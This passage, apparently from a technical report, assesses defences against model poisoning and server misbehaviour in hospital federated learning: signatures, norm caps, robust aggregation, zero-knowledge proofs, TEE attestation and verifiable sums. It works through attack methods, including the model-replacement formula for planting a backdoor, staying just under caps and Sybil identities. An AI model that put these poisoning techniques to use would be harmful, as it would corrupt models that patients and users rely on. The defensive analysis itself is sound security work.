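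These figures measure the judge's performance. A trusted server with the same judge would have excluded the same updates without a blockchain. The blockchain lets clients without such a server agree on one judge and one set of verdicts, and prevents any single client from overruling those verdicts. If the judge misses a poisoned update, the clients will agree on the wrong verdict and the ledger will preserve it.

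The judge also accuses many honest clients. Carney and colleagues report an F1 score of 70% to 75% for most of the training. This score combines the share of malicious updates that the judge catches (R) with the share of its accusations that are correct (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the judge catches 95% to 100% of malicious clients, only 54% to 62% of the clients it excludes are malicious. With 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, it would therefore exclude about 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones in a typical round.

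The malicious clients in the experiment only swapped labels, and a capable attacker would probably do better. The judge never changes during training and every client has a copy, so a malicious client can adjust its update until the judge accepts it. Carney and colleagues also assume that most clients are honest and that the public dataset is clean, and they leave other kinds of poisoning to future work.

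Privacy is also a concern because all clients see one another's updates, whereas in ordinary federated learning only the server does. The computing load is another concern, since 150 clients each checking every update makes 22,500 checks a round. Carney and colleagues found that the time to create the judge grows in proportion to the number of clients, but they did not measure the overhead of the blockchain itself.

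### Which one should the consortium use?

| | Log with witnesses | Permissioned blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | One operator | The members, by vote |
| Trust needed for a single shared history | Enough honest witnesses in common between devices and readers | Fewer than a third of the voters are dishonest |
| Who can block an entry | The operator | A third of the voters |
| Delay | Under a second for witnesses in Valsorda's directory; a few seconds for Rekor v2 | 4 to 13 seconds in LiFeChain |
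| Storage | The operator keeps everything, a witness one checkpoint per log | Every voting member keeps everything |
| Running cost | One service and some very small ones | A server for each voting member |

The case for a blockchain is strongest when the members cannot agree on one party to keep the record. This may be true of competing companies that train a model together, or of hospitals in countries whose authorities do not trust one another. With a blockchain, each member has its own copy of the record and can audit it without asking anyone. A hospital accused of sending a poisoned update can point to an entry that neither the office nor a rival could have altered alone.

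The consortium's hospitals already trust the office to build and sign every release. A blockchain would not remove the need for that trust, because the office could still replace the model after the last recorded round. A log with witnesses gives the hospitals most of the same audit trail for less money. They could act as the witnesses, since each would only have to store one checkpoint and check a proof of a few hundred bytes. If they worry that a log's operator might refuse entries, they can use two logs with different operators.

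The two can also be used together. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* proposes Ethereum as a witness for Rekor. The signatures stay in the cheap log, and the blockchain only has to help people confirm that they all see the same log.

Neither would have stopped hospital 13. The ledger would contain the correct hash of its poisoned update, and the log would contain a genuine entry for the release with the backdoor. These records would help an investigator trace the backdoor once somebody had discovered it.

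## Does signing every participant's update stop poisoning?

Hospitals can sign their client updates much as the office signs its releases. The server can then verify which hospital sent each update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the numbers in it came from honest training.

### What a hospital signs

In round 41, hospital 4 trains the shared model and computes its client update. If it signed only the update, an attacker who kept a copy could resend it in round 60 with a valid signature. The hospital therefore signs a short statement containing its name, the round number, a hash of the update, a hash of the shared model it started from, and a nonce (a number used only once). The server checks the signature with the public key it has on file for hospital 4, then compares each item with what it expects.

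| What the server checks | What this stops |
|---|---|
| The signature fits hospital 4's public key | Someone else sending an update in hospital 4's name |
| The update has the signed hash | Changes to the update on the way |
| The round is the current one and the nonce is new | Replay of an old update |
| The hash of the shared model is the current one | Adding a change to a model it was not computed from |
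| Hospital 4 is on the list of members | Updates from unregistered senders |

The hash of the shared model matters because a client update is a difference, which only makes sense when the server adds it to the model the hospital started from. If somebody on the network gave hospital 4 an outdated copy, the server would detect the wrong hash. In the training run between Utrecht and Heidelberg, signed statements would have let the server reject any client update that someone had swapped in the cloud storage. The server would also have to sign the shared model to protect it on its way to the clients.

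*iGRAIL* (Das, Banerjee and Mohanty, 2026), a design for hospitals, comes close to this scheme. Each hospital encrypts its update and signs a hash of the encrypted file together with its identity, the round number and a nonce. The signature does not cover the current shared model. A program on a blockchain then decides whether the update may enter the average:

v = a × I × S × F

Each factor is 1 if its check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The factor a stands for membership, I for the matching hash, S for the signature, and F for the current round and an unused nonce. If any check fails, v is zero and the server leaves the update out.

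When Das and colleagues tested their program, it accepted a valid submission and rejected a tampered one, a replayed one and an unauthorised one. The cryptography was fast, taking the sender 2.4 milliseconds on average to protect a 4 MB update and the receiver 2.5 milliseconds to verify it.

### What NVIDIA FLARE and Flower check

NVIDIA FLARE and Flower are widely used open-source frameworks for federated learning. FLARE's setup tool creates a certificate for each site in a project, and the server and sites use these certificates to identify each other when they connect. Flower offers a similar check as an option. The operator gives the server a list of the participants' public keys, and the server rejects anyone who cannot prove they hold a matching private key.

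Both checks keep strangers out, and an encrypted connection protects client updates in transit. But that protection ends when the connection closes. To prove a year later what hospital 13 sent, the consortium needs signatures on the updates themselves.

### A valid submission of 41

Suppose one weight in the shared model is 1.00 and hospital 13 wants it to be 3.00. The other 19 hospitals leave it at 1.00. If hospital 13 sends a model in which the weight is 3.00, averaging dilutes the attack:

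(19 × 1.00 + 3.00) / 20 = 1.10

So hospital 13 sends 41 instead:

(19 × 1.00 + 41.00) / 20 = 3.00

Hospital 13's client update for this weight is 41 − 1 = 40. The server checks the signature, the round, the nonce and the membership, and all four checks pass because hospital 13 is a member and did send this number.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this attack model replacement. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) gives the general formula for what the attacker has to send:

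L = (n/η)(X − G) + G

Here G is the shared model, X is the model the attacker wants, n is the number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. With n = 20 and η = 1, this gives 20 × 2 + 1 = 41. The same formula works for every weight at once, so an attacker can privately train a complete model with a backdoor and replace the shared model with it in a single round.

The formula assumes that the other clients' changes roughly cancel out. This is closest to true late in training, when the shared model has nearly converged. The attacker does not need to know n or η. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker can start with a small multiplier and raise it every round until the backdoor works. A multiplier below n/η does not replace the model completely, but the backdoor still works well.

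### Capping each change

The server can defend against this attack by limiting each hospital's change to 2. Hospital 13 can then move the weight by at most 2/20 = 0.1 per round, from 1.00 to 1.10 in the first. If the other hospitals kept sending back whatever value they received, the weight would still reach 3.00 after 20 rounds.

In practice the other hospitals would probably counteract this, because training on their own scans moves the weight towards 1.00. Suppose each of the 19 honest hospitals moves the weight a tenth of the way back to 1.00 in every round. The weight then stalls at about 2.05, where their combined updates cancel hospital 13's. If hospital 13 stops, the weight drifts back to 1.00. With four attackers, the malicious updates add 0.4 per round, and the weight passes 3.00 despite the honest hospitals' corrections.

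*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the same pattern for backdoors. A backdoor from a single client may fade over the rounds as the model forgets it. A lone attacker also has to use more poisoned data, which makes detection easier, whereas several clients can share the poisoning. The paper describes slow poisoning as more realistic than model replacement because it requires no special access to the system.

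Training at the honest hospitals may also correct a backdoor less than it corrects an ordinary error. None of these hospitals has scans with hospital 13's metal marker in the corner, so their training is unlikely to correct weights that matter only when the marker is present.

A cap usually limits the length of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Under a cap of 2, a hospital could change one weight by 2, four weights by 1 each, or a million weights by 0.002 each. The office has to choose the cap carefully because a very low one also slows honest training.

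The cap also relies on every hospital counting equally in the average. Under the weighted average that McMahan and colleagues used, hospital 13 could falsely claim to have 19 times as many scans as each of the others, and its signature on that claim would be valid. It would then account for half of the average, and a capped change of 2 would move the model weight by 1.0 per round instead of 0.1.

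### Attackers with and without a key

*Securing Federated Learning with Control-Flow Attestation* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) presents signatures and hashes as "effectively mitigating risks associated with model poisoning". In this design, clients sign a hash of each update and the server verifies it. The system also uses control-flow attestation, which checks that a program went through the expected steps in the expected order. The paper states as a theorem that the system can identify and discard malicious updates from compromised clients.

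The proof allows the attacker to intercept messages, control some of the clients and try to forge signatures, but it assumes that the attacker cannot reproduce the expected sequence of steps. The person at hospital 13 can easily relabel the scans and then run the unmodified training program, which takes every expected step. The hospital's genuine key signs the result, and Alsulaimawi's averaging algorithm adds every update that has a valid signature without examining its values.

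The paper reports a 100% success rate in verifying signatures over five rounds of training on two image datasets. It also reports 95% accuracy under poisoning, higher than for three other types of defence, but this comparison is weak evidence because it combines experiments with a literature review and theoretical analysis. Nothing in the algorithm explains why a valid signature would make a poisoned update less harmful.

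Das and colleagues use much the same cryptography and reach the opposite conclusion. They state that cryptographic checks cannot detect malicious parameters from an authenticated client, and that stopping these requires checks on the model itself or a more robust way of averaging. They are right, although one of their experiments could suggest otherwise. In it, three clients trained together, and one attacked from round 6. In ordinary federated learning, the server received a poisoned update and accuracy fell sharply. In the two systems with verification, the server rejected a tampered submission and accuracy held up. The experiment did not test a poisoned update with a valid signature, which both systems would have accepted.

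The disagreement is therefore about which attacker to assume. Signatures work very well against someone who lacks a member's key. If the attacker is a member, or has broken into a member's computer, a signature only shows whose key signed the update, which can help a later investigation.

A stronger version of Alsulaimawi's idea makes the client's device prove that it ran the right program. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) develops proofs of execution that even devices with very small processors can produce, and reports strong protection with modest overhead. Such a proof should stop hospital 13 from typing in 41 by hand. It would not stop someone from giving the scans false labels before the program reads them, because the device would still run the right program.

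### Comparing the updates with each other

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The median is the simplest example. The median of nineteen values of 1.00 and one of 41 is 1.00, so hospital 13's value does not change the result. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Krum, another common rule, selects the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours and uses it for the whole model.

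These rules work best when honest updates resemble one another, but hospitals often have very different patients. Suppose 15 hospitals send 1.00 for a weight and five children's hospitals send 1.40. The average is 1.10, but the median is 1.00, the same as it would be without the children's hospitals.

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, measured the damage from poisoning and the side effects of the defences. They simulated 20 participants, four of them malicious, learning to distinguish nine types of tissue in images of the colon. In the first of five attacks, the malicious participants added random noise to their updates. In the second, they reversed the sign of every number, so that their updates pointed away from what they had learned. In the other three, known as LIE, Min-Max and Fang, they could see all the honest updates and crafted their own to look normal. The table shows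 the final accuracy in percent when the participants had different mixtures of tissue types. PoCQ is the paper's own defence.

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 45.5 | 77.6 |
| Random noise | 74.7 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 44.2 | 76.8 |
| Reversed sign | 67.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 42.5 | 77.2 |
| LIE | 77.0 | 75.1 | 76.2 | 55.3 | 76.7 |
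| Min-Max | 75.6 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 46.4 | 76.3 |
| Fang | 76.8 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 41.9 | 76.4 |

Four attackers did surprisingly little harm to the plain average. Reversing the sign of their updates lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and no other attack lowered it by more than 3. When all participants had similar data, the worst attack lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Under the Fang attack, the median did 8 points worse than no defence. Krum did badly even without an attack, because it selects one participant's update, which cannot represent 20 different collections of images.

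To control a fifth of the participants, an attacker would have to take over four of the consortium's 20 hospitals, or an enormous number of phones in a keyboard app, so attempts to make a model generally worse may not be the most pressing danger. Backdoors need far fewer attackers. In the word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 compromised clients among 80,000 were enough to plant one. None of the five attacks in the table plants a backdoor.

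### PoCQ

Proof of Contribution Quality (PoCQ) has no central server, so participants check one another and record the results on a blockchain. Each round has four main steps.

1. Each participant publishes a signed hash of its update, along with the size of its change to each of the model's four blocks of weights.

2. It then sends the update itself to between four and six validators, which are other participants. The hash of the previous block determines who checks whom, so nobody can choose a friendly validator. Because everyone has to publish a hash first, an attacker cannot adapt an update to the honest ones from the same round. If a participant copies somebody else's update exactly, the identical hash gives it away.

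3. The validator compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds. It rejects the update if at least two of the four blocks have changed by more than 2.5 times the median amount or less than a tenth of it. It also rejects an update that points in roughly the opposite direction to the median.

4. The validator publishes its vote and the numbers behind it. Anyone can recompute the part about size, and the network expels validators whose votes contradict their numbers. A participant whose updates are rejected repeatedly loses reputation and has to sit out for a few rounds.

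A submission of 41 would fail the size test if the attacker had scaled up the whole update. In the experiment, PoCQ rejected 93% of updates with random noise and 91% of updates with reversed signs, but only about 1% of honest updates on average. It added 296 milliseconds per participant per round, about 8% of the 3.6 seconds that training took.

PoCQ did much worse against attackers who could see the honest updates. It kept out 7.5% of the Fang updates, 5% of the Min-Max updates and none of the LIE updates. The LIE updates looked more normal than the honest ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction as the median and 0 means no relation, they averaged 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. Abed and colleagues note that real attackers would not see every update in their system, so this test was harsher than reality. But a patient attacker at hospital 13 could learn from the votes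 what the validators accept.

The defence also needs an honest majority. Accuracy was still 77.6% when 8 of 20 participants reversed the sign of their updates, but it fell to 13.2% when 10 did, and PoCQ excluded 96% of the honest updates. The attackers all pushed in the same direction, which shifted the median until the honest participants looked like the outliers. PoCQ still reached 73.1% when 11 of 20 participants sent random noise, which has no common direction.

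Attackers can also come closer to a majority when other participants drop out. In one test, six validators voted dishonestly while four other participants carried out the Fang attack. PoCQ expelled all six validators but also suspended four honest participants. Four of the remaining ten participants were then attackers, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

### When the server cannot see the updates

All the defences so far require somebody to look at individual updates. But many systems protect patients' privacy with secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

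One way to do this is to use random masks that cancel out. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 secretly agree on the number 700. Hospital 1 adds it to its update of 0.04 and sends 700.04. Hospital 2 subtracts it from its update of 0.01 and sends −699.99. The server adds the two and gets the correct total, 0.05, but neither number is useful by itself. With 20 hospitals, every pair agrees on such a mask for every weight.

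The same masks also hide hospital 13's change of 40. It looks as random as everyone else's numbers, so the server cannot cap it, compare it with others or compute a median. Hospital 13 can still sign the masked update, and the signature still stops outsiders from altering it. But if the sum is strange, the server cannot tell from the signed records which hospital caused it.

### Proving a bound without showing the update

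*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this conflict between privacy and inspection. It lets each client prove that its hidden update obeys a public rule, such as a cap on the update's length. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about the update except that it obeys the rule.

EIFFeL begins by splitting each number into shares. To hide the number 5, for example, hospital 4 picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 (8, 11 and 14) to three other hospitals, one each. Any two of these values determine the line, but one alone reveals nothing about the 5. Hospital 5 hides the number 2 in the line 2 + x and gives the same three hospitals 3, 4 and 5. Each recipient adds its two values, and the sums are 11, 15 and 19. These lie on the line 7 + 4x, so the server can calculate the total, 7, from them,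 but neither of the original numbers. If more hospitals might conspire, the hospitals use curves that take more points to determine.

Each client must also prove that its update obeys the rule. The client writes the rule as additions and multiplications, such as squaring every change and adding up the squares. It encodes the inputs of all the multiplications in two polynomials, f and g, and the results in a third, h. If the client calculated correctly, h = f · g. After the client sends out shares of h, the server picks a random number r. Working only with shares, the other clients help the server test whether f(r) · g(r) = h(r) and whether the final result satisfies the rule. Two different polynomials of this kind match at only a tiny fraction of the possible values of r, so a cheating client is almost certain to fail. For a rule with 4,000 multiplications and the 56-bit numbers used in the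 paper, the chance of passing with a false calculation is at most about one in nine trillion.

Some of the clients that help with the test may lie. EIFFeL uses an error-correcting code to recover the right result if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With 20 hospitals, it can tolerate five malicious ones. The server leaves out every update that failed the test and sums the rest, so an attacker cannot block the training by sending one bad update per round. If the server wrongly excludes an honest hospital, the hospital can prove this from public records, and the others stop the round.

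With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a model to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as one trained without poisoning, and took 2.4 seconds per round. The work it requires grows with the square of the number of clients and in proportion to the number of values in an update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran their standard timing tests with updates of 1,000 values, whereas the fairly small model in the PoCQ experiments has 1.66 million weights. They suggest compressing updates before checking them.

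EIFFeL would exclude hospital 13's change of 40, but it would accept a change just below the cap in every round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' definition of security allows for this, since the final sum contains the updates of all honest clients plus the well-formed updates of some malicious ones. The server also has to choose a suitable cap, which they assume it can do with a small, clean public dataset. The rule applies to only one update at a time, so it cannot compare the hospitals with each other, as a median does.

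### Fake hospitals

Caps, medians and votes all depend on how many participants are honest, so an attacker benefits from posing as several participants, which is called a Sybil attack. If hospital 13 invents ten clinics and enrols them, the consortium has 30 members, and 11 of them send the maximum change of 2. Together they move the weight by 22/30, or about 0.73, per round instead of 0.1. With 20 invented clinics, hospital 13 would control 21 of 40 members and could set the median to any value.

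Signatures alone don't stop a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants, because a computer can generate 20 key pairs in a moment. Alsulaimawi lists Sybil resistance among the guarantees of signing and control-flow attestation, but that resistance depends on how a public key gets onto the server's list.

The consortium can handle fake members through registration. Before it adds a key, the office could ask for a hospital licence and a signed contract, and telephone the hospital to confirm the key. An attacker would then have to invent a convincing hospital for each fake member. Registration also stops an expelled hospital from returning the next day with a new key. The office can check 20 hospitals this way, but an app cannot do the same for millions of users, and an attacker may be able to buy phones or accounts in bulk.

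Hospitals also need protection from fake members that the server invents. Under secure aggregation, a dishonest server could run a round with hospital 4 and 19 fake hospitals. It would know the 19 fake updates, so it could subtract them from the sum to get hospital 4's update. EIFFeL therefore has clients register their keys on a public board, where each client can register only for itself and everyone can see who is taking part. Someone still has to confirm that the names on the board belong to real hospitals.

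Registration does not help when an attacker takes over real members. If six of the 20 hospitals used the same IT contractor, one break-in at the contractor could give the attacker six registered identities, one more than EIFFeL can tolerate.

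## How can participants check the server that combines their updates?

Suppose all 20 hospitals send honest client updates in round 41, but the office's server leaves out hospital 4's update and adds one of its own. The office signs the resulting model and sends it back. Every hospital finds the signature valid, because the office did sign the model, but the signature doesn't show how the office calculated the model. No hospital can check the calculation, because each knows only its own update.

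The hospitals could recompute the average if everyone saw all 20 updates, as in FIDELIS, but updates can reveal information about patients. Hospitals can check the server without seeing each other's updates if it either runs on special hardware that reports which program combined them or supplies a mathematical proof that the result is correct.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If the office runs its averaging program in a TEE, remote attestation lets hospital 4 check from a distance which program is running there. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, describe how Meta uses it to collect statistics from phones. In the consortium it would work like this:

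1. Publish. The office publishes the source code of the averaging program and the hash of the finished program.

2. Measure. When the program starts, the hardware records its hash and the hash of its settings.

3. Report. The hardware signs a report that contains these hashes and a new public key belonging to the program. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.

4. Compare. Hospital 4 checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.

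5. Encrypt. The hospital uses the public key in the report to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and sends its update.

If the report did not include the public key, the office could forward a genuine report from a genuine TEE and attach its own key. The settings matter too, because a correct averaging program with a minimum of one participant would accept hospital 4's update alone and reveal it by returning it as the average.

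A published hash shows what a program does only if outsiders can connect it to the source code. They can do this by compiling the code themselves and checking whether they get the same hash. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file. Many build tools prevent this by inserting the date, which changes the hash.

The report also has to cover the software underneath the program, since a modified operating system inside the TEE could alter the program after it is measured. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's version, in which the chip measures only a small piece of start-up software. This software measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, and so on up to the application. Google kept the first piece small enough for one expert to review completely.

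### PAPAYA

Meta's training system for phones sends as little data as possible to a TEE. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that moving 1,000 client updates of 20 MB each into a TEE would take about 6.5 seconds. Each phone therefore hides its update with a random mask generated from a 16-byte seed. It sends the masked update to an ordinary server and only the seed to the TEE, which receives 16 kB in total instead of 20 GB. The server adds up the masked updates. The TEE regenerates the masks from the seeds and sends their total to the server, which subtracts it to get the sum of the updates without seeing any single one.

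PAPAYA assumes a server that follows the rules but may try to see the data. Because the server adds up the updates outside the TEE, a dishonest server could add 40 to the total before or after removing the masks, and the phones' attestation check would still succeed. Eichner and colleagues add that outsiders have no way to verify what the system does.

### Google's confidential federated computations

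Before a phone in Google's system sends its data, it specifies which programs may process that data. A program called the ledger, which runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), enforces this restriction. The ledger holds the decryption keys and tracks their use, but it is not a public record like a blockchain.

1. The phone receives a task, an access policy and the ledger's attestation report, which contains the ledger's public key. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, the order in which they run, how often they may do so, and what they may release.

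2. The phone checks the report and the policy. It encrypts its data with a new key, then encrypts that key with the ledger's public key in a way that binds it to the policy. If anyone changes the policy later, decryption fails.

3. The phone uploads everything to ordinary storage, where Google can keep the data but not read it.

4. A processing program starts in another TEE and asks the ledger for the key. The ledger checks the program's own attestation report against the policy, and whether the policy still permits another use.

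5. The program decrypts the data, combines it with data from other phones and releases only the kind of result that the policy allows.

The phone only has to verify the ledger, which verifies all the other programs for it. The ledger handles keys rather than data, so large uploads don't slow it down.

A phone also needs a rule for which ledger programs and policies to accept. Google signs an endorsement of each program and policy and publishes it in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Phones can require proof of the log entry. Anyone who watches the log for Google's signing key can then find every program that might process the data. If Google instead stored a list of approved hashes on every phone, outsiders would have to inspect the phones one by one. With the log, Google could still endorse a program that leaks data, but not secretly. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require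 an independent auditor's endorsement, but Google's production system did not require one when they last revised the paper in March 2025.

Google first used the system to find words missing from its phone keyboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports finding 3,600 new Indonesian words in two days. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google then used the system to analyse voice recordings. A language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts by topic, and Google sees only approximate totals.

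*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the keyboard's own models now train this way too. The policy contains the complete Python training program, whereas users of the previous system could not verify what the server ran. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of training models themselves, and TEEs in Google's data centres do the training, which made it faster and the models more accurate. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it proposed in 2024 that depends on who controls the data rather than where the data stays. Hospitals that joined a consortium because they may not share scans would need legal advice on whether an encrypted upload counts as sharing.

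### Rollback and forking attacks

An attested program can still leak data if the server's operator runs it more often than intended. Google's programs add random noise to results to hide each person's contribution, a method called differential privacy. If the operator repeats a calculation 100 times with fresh noise and averages the results, the typical error falls to a tenth of that from a single run.

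Using the same noise every time does not hide a hospital's update. Suppose the updates for one weight add up to 0.40 with hospital 4 and 0.36 without it, and the noise is 0.07. The operator runs the program both ways, gets 0.47 and 0.43, and subtracts. The noise cancels, leaving 0.04, which is exactly hospital 4's update for that weight.

The program therefore has to remember which data it has already used. In a rollback attack on a TEE, the operator returns the program to a state from before it used the data. In a forking attack, the operator starts two copies from the same state, and each runs as if it were the only one. An operator could use either attack to learn private data, or to repeat a round with different hospitals until it got the model it wanted.

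A TEE loses its memory when it crashes. It can save an encrypted copy of its state on an ordinary disk, but the operator can later hand back an old copy, which decrypts as well as the newest one. If the TEE saves nothing, it must start again after every crash. The operator could also pretend that the TEE has crashed while secretly continuing the old run with clients it controls.

Google's ledger keeps its usage records in memory with the decryption keys, so restarting it to erase the records also destroys the keys. Several TEEs hold copies of the ledger so that it can survive a single crash, and they agree on every change through the Raft consensus protocol.

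In an example from Daly and colleagues, a training program runs for 1,000 rounds, saves its state after each one and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from the one saved after round 199, because it would then release a second version of the round-200 model with different noise.

### Clients that audit the server

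The ledger's protection involves a lot of code, and the ledger loses its state if most of the TEEs crash together. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), Takagi and Hasegawa of LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, propose a simpler TEE program that clients supervise.

In every round, the server starts a fresh copy of the program and gives it the chain of reports from earlier rounds, each containing the hash of the one before. The latest report lists a random group of clients as auditors. They check the new copy's attestation report and confirm that they have not already approved another continuation of the same chain. The program combines the client updates only after enough auditors have signed. It also selects the auditors for the next round.

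To fork the training into two versions, the server would need two sets of signatures from the same group of auditors. Suppose the group has 129 auditors, 13 of them dishonest, and each version needs 90 signatures. Two versions would need 180, but the group can supply at most 142, because the 116 honest auditors sign only once and the dishonest ones at most twice. Random selection keeps the server from filling the group with its accomplices. Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors are enough to meet a target failure probability of around one in 100 million when 10% of clients are dishonest and 10% drop out.

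The consortium is small enough for every hospital to audit every round. If it required 14 of its 20 hospitals to agree, as a permissioned blockchain would, it could tolerate six dishonest hospitals.

| | PAPAYA | Google's system | Client auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done in TEEs | Removing masks from a sum | Combining data or training on it | Combining updates and adding noise |
| Who can check the program | Participating phones | Phones, and outsiders through a public log | Participating clients |
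| Protection against forking | Assumes an operator that follows the rules | Several TEEs share keys and usage records | Random clients approve each round |
| Status | Meta has used it in production | Google uses it in production | Research design |

### Honest programs and poisoned updates

All three systems mainly limit what the server can learn. If hospital 13 sends its weight of 41 to a correctly attested averaging program, the program decrypts it, averages it with the others and returns 3.00. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same point about secure aggregation.

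A TEE can still help against poisoning, because the program inside it can examine individual updates without revealing them to the office. The program could cap each update or use a median, and the hospitals could confirm this from the published code. Differential privacy usually includes such a cap, since the noise can hide a participant only if their influence is limited. An attacker could still stay just below the cap in every round.

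Google's newer training system also rules out sending 41, because phones upload data and the TEEs calculate the changes to the weights. An attacker can still upload mislabelled data, but this was the much weaker of the two attacks in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test. Intel's OpenFL can do something similar by putting TEEs at the clients, so the server can check which program trained on the data. Neither design would catch relabelled scans from hospital 13.

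Google's programs can also load settings and starting weights that the operator supplies when training begins, and these need not appear in the public log. The operator could therefore supply a starting model that contains a backdoor. The consortium could prevent this by writing the hash of the agreed starting model into the published program. The operator's inputs do not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the program adds its noise whatever the starting weights are.

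### Trust in the chip

Remote attestation requires the hospitals to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose certificate is used to verify every report. Eichner and colleagues argue that trust is still divided between the manufacturer and the operator, because in their design the data is exposed only if the operator is dishonest and also finds a flaw in the hardware.

Such flaws are fairly common. A side-channel attack infers secrets from a program's running time, memory access pattern or message sizes. The first version of Eichner and colleagues' system did not address these attacks, and Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding more. For statistics on Android's safety features, Google now combines the TEE with a new form of secure aggregation. Individual contributions stay encrypted even inside the TEE, and small committees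 of phones help decrypt only the noisy total. This protects the data if the hardware fails. However, the program then can't check individual updates for poisoning unless the hospitals add proofs such as EIFFeL's.

Physical attacks are more troubling for attestation itself. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three that researchers have demonstrated by attaching equipment to a server's memory. They demonstrated the latest on recent generations of Intel's Xeon server processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that it also works on AMD chips. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what their TEEs protect against, and AMD plans no fix.

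In a separate notice, Intel (2025) acknowledges that the two earlier attacks can reach the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a key could run an altered averaging program on an ordinary computer and sign a false report that the published program was running in a genuine TEE, and the hospitals would see nothing wrong.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers. But the office, which the hospitals want to check, has that access if the server is in its own building. The hospitals would be safer if the server were in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the model, because the office would then need an accomplice there.

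### Proofs that the sum is correct

Cryptographic proofs do not depend on special hardware. The simplest ones use fingerprints that can be combined to give the fingerprint of the combined update. As a toy example, let the fingerprint of a number u be 2ᵘ. Hospital 1 has the update 3 and publishes the signed fingerprint 8. Hospital 2 has the update 4 and publishes 16. If the server reports a total of 7, anyone can check that 8 × 16 = 128 = 2⁷. If the server leaves out hospital 2's update or reports a total of 8, the check fails.

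In this example, anyone could work out the update from the fingerprint. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, which makes this infeasible, and many add a random value so that nobody can identify an update by trying likely ones.

Proofs of a plain sum now take little computation. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (2025) reports that, for a model with a million weights, each client needs about 2.8 seconds to create its fingerprints and 10 milliseconds to check the result. The server needs about 15 milliseconds to combine the fingerprints of 1,000 clients. The scheme works with secure aggregation, so the server does not have to see the updates.

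Other designs divide the work between two servers. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses fingerprints whose size does not grow with the model. But two-server schemes generally rely on the servers not conspiring, which *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) calls a strong assumption. The consortium could let a hospital run the second server, as long as the others trusted it not to conspire with the office.

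A correct sum still includes hospital 13's 41. It is harder to prove that the server also applied a defence against poisoning correctly, because rules such as the median require sorting, and every comparison has to work without revealing the numbers. *PRoVeFL* (2026) has several servers check one another's work on a trimmed mean. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use a single server and choose a rule that is easier to prove:

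1. Each client publishes a commitment, a kind of hidden fingerprint, for every weight it sends, and gives the server the weights themselves.

2. The server measures how closely each client's weights point in the same direction as everyone's combined. It drops those below a fixed threshold and averages the rest.

3. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it calculated the similarities, the exclusions and the average correctly. Every valid submission has to appear in the proofs, so the server cannot quietly omit a hospital.

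The proofs do not reveal which clients the server excluded, or how many. Otherwise an attacker could adjust its submissions until the server accepted them.

Across six attacks, three datasets and different shares of malicious clients, the method lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, about the same as median aggregation (2.8). The team's earlier filter, which is too complex to prove efficiently, lost 1.8. The tests did not include backdoor attacks. The method also compares only the directions of submissions, and the server restores each submission's original length before averaging. The consortium would need an additional cap to stop a very large submission that points in the right direction.

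At the scale that Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, creating and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Both the time and the size grow with the number of weights times the number of clients. If 20 hospitals trained a model with 1.66 million weights, like the one in the PoCQ experiments, they would publish 33 million commitments per round. At about 29 bytes each, that is almost 1 GB before any proofs. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that medical projects could accept minutes or even hours of extra computation because they spend far longer collecting scans. However, their server sees every update, so the hospitals could check the office's arithmetic but would still have to trust it with their privacy.

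### From the last round to the release

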